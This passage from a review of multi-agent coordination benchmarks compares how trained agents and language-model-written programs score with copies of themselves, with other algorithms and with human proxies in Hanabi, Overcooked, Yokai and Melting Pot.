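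Off-belief agents played well with each other but scored lowest of the nine algorithms with outsiders. Lucas and Allen suggest that these agents depend on their partners reaching the same unique policy, which no other algorithm is likely to find. Other-Play helped plain SAD agents with outsiders, but did not help agents that also trained with the auxiliary task. Any-Play scored highest with outsiders, at 14.2, which is far below what any of these agents scores with its own copies.

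Across the nine algorithms, the correlation between the same-algorithm and inter-algorithm scores was only 0.24, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with nine data points. The inter-algorithm score also depends on the pool, and Lucas and Allen warn that researchers can bias a pool towards one family of methods. Of the 104 agents they took from earlier work, 74 used SAD. Off-belief agents do not use it, so the pool contained few agents trained by similar methods.

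Simmons and colleagues found a smaller drop in their version of Lunar Lander. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 280.1 with new partners made the same way as their training partners, and 232.6 with partners made differently. Agents from population-based training fell from 277.9 to 242.9. Part of each drop comes from partners with simulated human limits, which were hard for every agent to play with.

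### What the game demands

A test can only reveal coordination problems that the game contains. The standard Overcooked kitchens contain few, since practice in unfamiliar positions closes much of the gap between self-play and cross-play. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that such practice would not be enough to close the gap.

Its kitchens differ in how a cook who can't see the recipe can learn it. In the grounded coordination kitchens, the cook can press the button that reveals the recipe for a penalty. The test-time kitchens have no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and can use that feedback to develop a shared code as they play. In the demonstration kitchens, a cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredient its partner puts in the pot. The table gives average cross-play scores between ten runs of each method.

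| Kitchen | Self-play | Self-play with added starting states | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-time convention, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-time convention, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demonstration, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demonstration, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

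The best method depends on the kitchen. Fictitious Co-Play ranked first in four kitchens and last in the other two, where its agents scored poorly even when paired with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues trained it with a small pool of partners and expect a larger pool might help.

The programs written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 later did far better in all six kitchens. GPT-6 Astra could not name the kitchens, but both Claude models that Chirra and colleagues tested could, which suggests that their training data included descriptions of this public test.

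Methods rank differently in Yokai, which became a benchmark in 2026, than in Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues compare published results for the nine-card version in which agents have perfect memory. Ordinary IPPO scored 7.5 in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play. Other-Play had the best cross-play score of the trained networks, 4.8. Off-belief learning, which is among the strongest methods in Hanabi, reached only 2.8. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 7.0 in both self-play and cross-play. With imperfect memory, Other-Play agents scored zero even with their training partners, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 across runs. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 with imperfect memory, but played only 25 games.

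DeepMind's Melting Pot extends this kind of test to mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict. Trained agents play alongside held-out agents, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority, and the score is the average reward of the trained agents alone. Agents can therefore score high either by cooperating well with strangers or by exploiting them.

### Proxies for people

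Testing with people is slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025) built four stand-ins for human Hanabi players, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They trained networks to imitate 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a Hanabi website, then improved the networks through self-play with a penalty for deviating from human play, much like the one used in Diplomacy.

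The researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train against them. Entrants register an experiment in advance and get 1,000 games. They may also use 3,079 published human games. An optional second test measures how well their agent predicts human moves.

The two-player proxies are the bots trained on human games in Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi tests. Networks guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs have the best score so far in those tests, 21.75. The proxies average 23.80 in self-play. The table adds two methods to the test results, leaves out agents that had a description of human conventions, and orders the rest by their score with other runs.

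| Agent | With other runs | With the human proxies |
|---|---|---|
| High-entropy IPPO | 24.43 | 11.64 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6, with IPPO | 24.32 | 14.92 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4, original version | 23.76 | 19.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 19.50 | 19.34 |
| Ordinary IPPO | 15.63 | 13.60 |

Raising the entropy coefficient made IPPO agents agree almost perfectly with each other but did not improve their scores with the human proxies. The top three methods rank in the opposite order in the last column. If we include the programs from the three other language models that Chirra and colleagues tested, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.07, so for these methods the standard test does not predict the score with human proxies.

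The inter-algorithm test is no better at predicting how off-belief learning does with the proxies. Off-belief learning came last in Lucas and Allen's pool but has the highest score with the proxies in this table. An agent can therefore do badly with other algorithms' private codes and still handle human conventions.

The proxies are limited because all the human games follow the H-group conventions, so a high score shows only that an agent can play with people who know that system. The published two-player games average 23.37 points, far above what casual players would score. Dizdarević and colleagues note that the proxies use the whole game so far and can respond when a partner plays unusually. But the proxies learned from games in which both players used the same system, so their response to a partner with unfamiliar conventions may not resemble a person's. The researchers checked the proxies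 against recorded games and against the plain imitations, but neither check had a person play with a proxy.

### Do the rankings hold with people?

Few studies have tested the same agents both with other agents and with people, and their results are mixed. In Overcooked, Kang and colleagues' state-blocking agent came first in both tests. Jha and colleagues' cross-environment agents had the highest cross-play score, but E3T agents scored higher with people. In Hanabi, the Other-Play agent beat the self-play agent by about one point in cross-play and by 6.6 points with people.

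People's preferences can also differ from scores, as they did in Jha and colleagues' study. Lucas and Allen describe an experiment by Siu and colleagues in which people reacted strongly against a Hanabi agent with one of the best cross-play scores and preferred one that was not optimized for cross-play.

These comparisons cover only a few methods each, often with a single trained agent per method, so one lucky training run can change how the methods rank. Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 people that should avoid this problem, because it includes ten separately trained agents for each of four methods. They will compare its ranking with the one from cross-play.

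The ranking can also depend on who the partners are. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), people played Hanabi with unfamiliar partners without knowing which were machines. Two agents built from human data were better partners overall than human experts with more than 500 hours of play. Experts did clearly better than the agents when paired with other experts, but the agents tended to do better with non-experts. Each group played few games, so the standard errors are large.
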